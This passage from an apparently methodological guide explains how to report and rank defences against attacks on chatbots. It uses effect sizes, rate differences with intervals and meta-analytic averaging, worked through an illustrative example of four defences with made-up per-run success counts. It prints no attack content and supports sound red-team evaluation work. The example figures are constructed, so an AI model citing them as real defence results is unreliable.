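Dividing both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ = (n − z²) / (n + z²)

With z = 1.96, the lower limit is slightly below 0 for three runs per group, 0.13 for five, 0.44 for ten and 0.77 for thirty. These limits are lower than those calculated earlier for bell curves with equal spread (0.31 for five runs and 0.73 for ten) because they allow for the worst case. They are therefore a cautious choice for saturated rates, which don't follow bell curves. Feng and Cliff tested their intervals on groups of 10 and 30, so the value for five runs is an extrapolation.

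### Reading the pair

The next table covers the combinations of Cohen's d and Cliff's delta that readers are most likely to see, ignoring their signs. It treats runs as the observations throughout.

| Combination | Example | What you can conclude | What you can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate d, delta below 1 | Chatbots X and Y: d = 0.8, delta = 0.44 | The groups overlap, and delta shows how often one beats the other | That the difference matters in practice (here it is 4 points) |
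| Large d, delta of 1 | Defence A: d = 3.6, delta = 1 | The groups didn't overlap, and the gap was several times the variation between runs | That the gap is wide, that a defence with a larger d is better, or that future runs won't overlap |
| Undefined d, delta of 1 | 100 percent in every run against 0 percent in every run | Each system gave the same rate every time, and the two rates differ | That the gap is 100 points, since 100 against 99 gives the same pair |
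| Undefined d, delta of 0 | 0 percent in every run on both systems | This test found no difference | That the systems are equally robust |

In the last two rows, the statistics carry almost no information without the success rates and an interval for their difference.

Less often, d is modest while delta is 1. Suppose attacks on one system succeed 100 times out of 100 in each of five runs, and attacks on another succeed 99, 99, 99, 99 and 0 times. Every run on the first system has more successes than any run on the second, so delta is 1. But the run with no successes raises the pooled standard deviation to 31 points, so d is only 0.66. Neither number describes the second system well. Either it stopped every attack in one run and almost none in the others, or something went wrong in the last run, and the researcher needs to find out which.

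### The four defences written up

The following table shows the procedure's results for the running example. Differences are relative to the no-defence condition, and their intervals use Welch's method on the five runs in each condition.

| Condition | Successes in each run of 100 | Success rate (percent) | SD between runs (points) | Rate difference (points, 95 percent interval) | Delta | d over runs |
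|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96, 97, 98, 99, 100 | 98 | 1.6 | | | |
| A | 85, 87, 89, 91, 93 | 89 | 3.2 | 9 (5.1 to 12.9) | 1 | 3.6 |
| B | 5, 20, 40, 60, 75 | 40 | 28.5 | 58 (22.6 to 93.4) | 1 | 2.9 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 97 (95.0 to 99.0) | 1 | 73 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 (96.0 to 100.0) | 1 | Withheld: no variation with D |

A results paragraph to go with it could read:

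> Attacks succeeded in 98 percent of attempts with no defence, 89 percent with Defence A, 40 percent with B, 1 percent with C and 0 percent with D. The reductions were 9 percentage points for A (95 percent interval 5.1 to 12.9), 58 for B (22.6 to 93.4), 97 for C (95.0 to 99.0) and 98 for D (96.0 to 100.0). B's runs ranged from 5 to 75 successes per 100 attempts. D stopped all 500 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.76 percent if attempts are independent. Each condition had five runs of 100 attempts on the same 100 prompts, with a new random seed for each run, so the intervals for the reductions do not cover new prompts. Every run with a defence had a lower success rate than every run without one, so Cliff's delta was 1 for all four defences (lower limit 0.13; exact Mann-Whitney p = 0.008). Cohen's d over runs was 3.6 for A, 2.9 for B and 73 for C. These values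 do not rank the defences, because d depends on spread as well as success rates. The table omits d for D because D's results did not vary.

The paragraph would still make sense without its last four sentences, so a short paper could move them to an appendix. If a paper gave only those four sentences, readers couldn't tell that A barely works.

D's interval needs the extra sentence about 0.76 percent because its width comes entirely from the runs with no defence. All five runs with D had a success rate of 0, so Welch's method treats that rate as exactly 0.

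### Ranking, averaging and "maximum" effects

Comparing defences directly, in percentage points, is a better way to rank them than comparing their d values. Defence A let through 49 more attacks per hundred than B, with an interval from 13.7 to 84.3, so B is clearly better in this test even though A has the larger d. B let through 39 more than C (3.6 to 74.4). C let through one more than D, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so five runs aren't enough to tell which of those two is better. Ranking by d would put D ahead of C by 14 units, which makes D look clearly better.

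Averaging values of d across studies is just as risky. Suppose four laboratories had each tested one of the defences and published the four values of d, including 87.7 for D. A meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies, could average them in at least three ways:

| Method | Average d |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 41.9 |
| Weighted by precision, assuming one true effect | 3.4 |
| Weighted by precision, allowing the true effect to vary | 9.7 |

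The weights come from the usual approximation for the variance of d:

1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

When d is large, the last term makes up most of the variance, so the variance grows with the square of d. The variance is about 269 for C and about 1 for A, so A gets more than 250 times as much weight as C. The weighted average of 3.4 therefore reflects almost only A and B, and the two defences that worked best, C and D, barely affect it. The simple average has the opposite problem, because C and D determine almost all of it.

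Leaving out studies with an undefined d would bias the result in another way, because it would remove comparisons in which attacks always succeeded on one system and always failed on the other, along with those that found no difference. Averaging delta avoids the huge values, but here the average is 1, as it would be for four defences like A. The mean rate difference of 65.5 points has a clear meaning, but an average over such different defences isn't very useful. A meta-analysis of attack success should start from the counts, which is another reason to publish them for every run.

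A delta of 1 can be accurately reported as "complete separation in all 25 pairs of runs". It is the largest value the statistic can take, but that does not make it a "maximum effect". Even the customary label, "large effect", is misleading for a nine-point reduction that leaves attackers succeeding 89 percent of the time.
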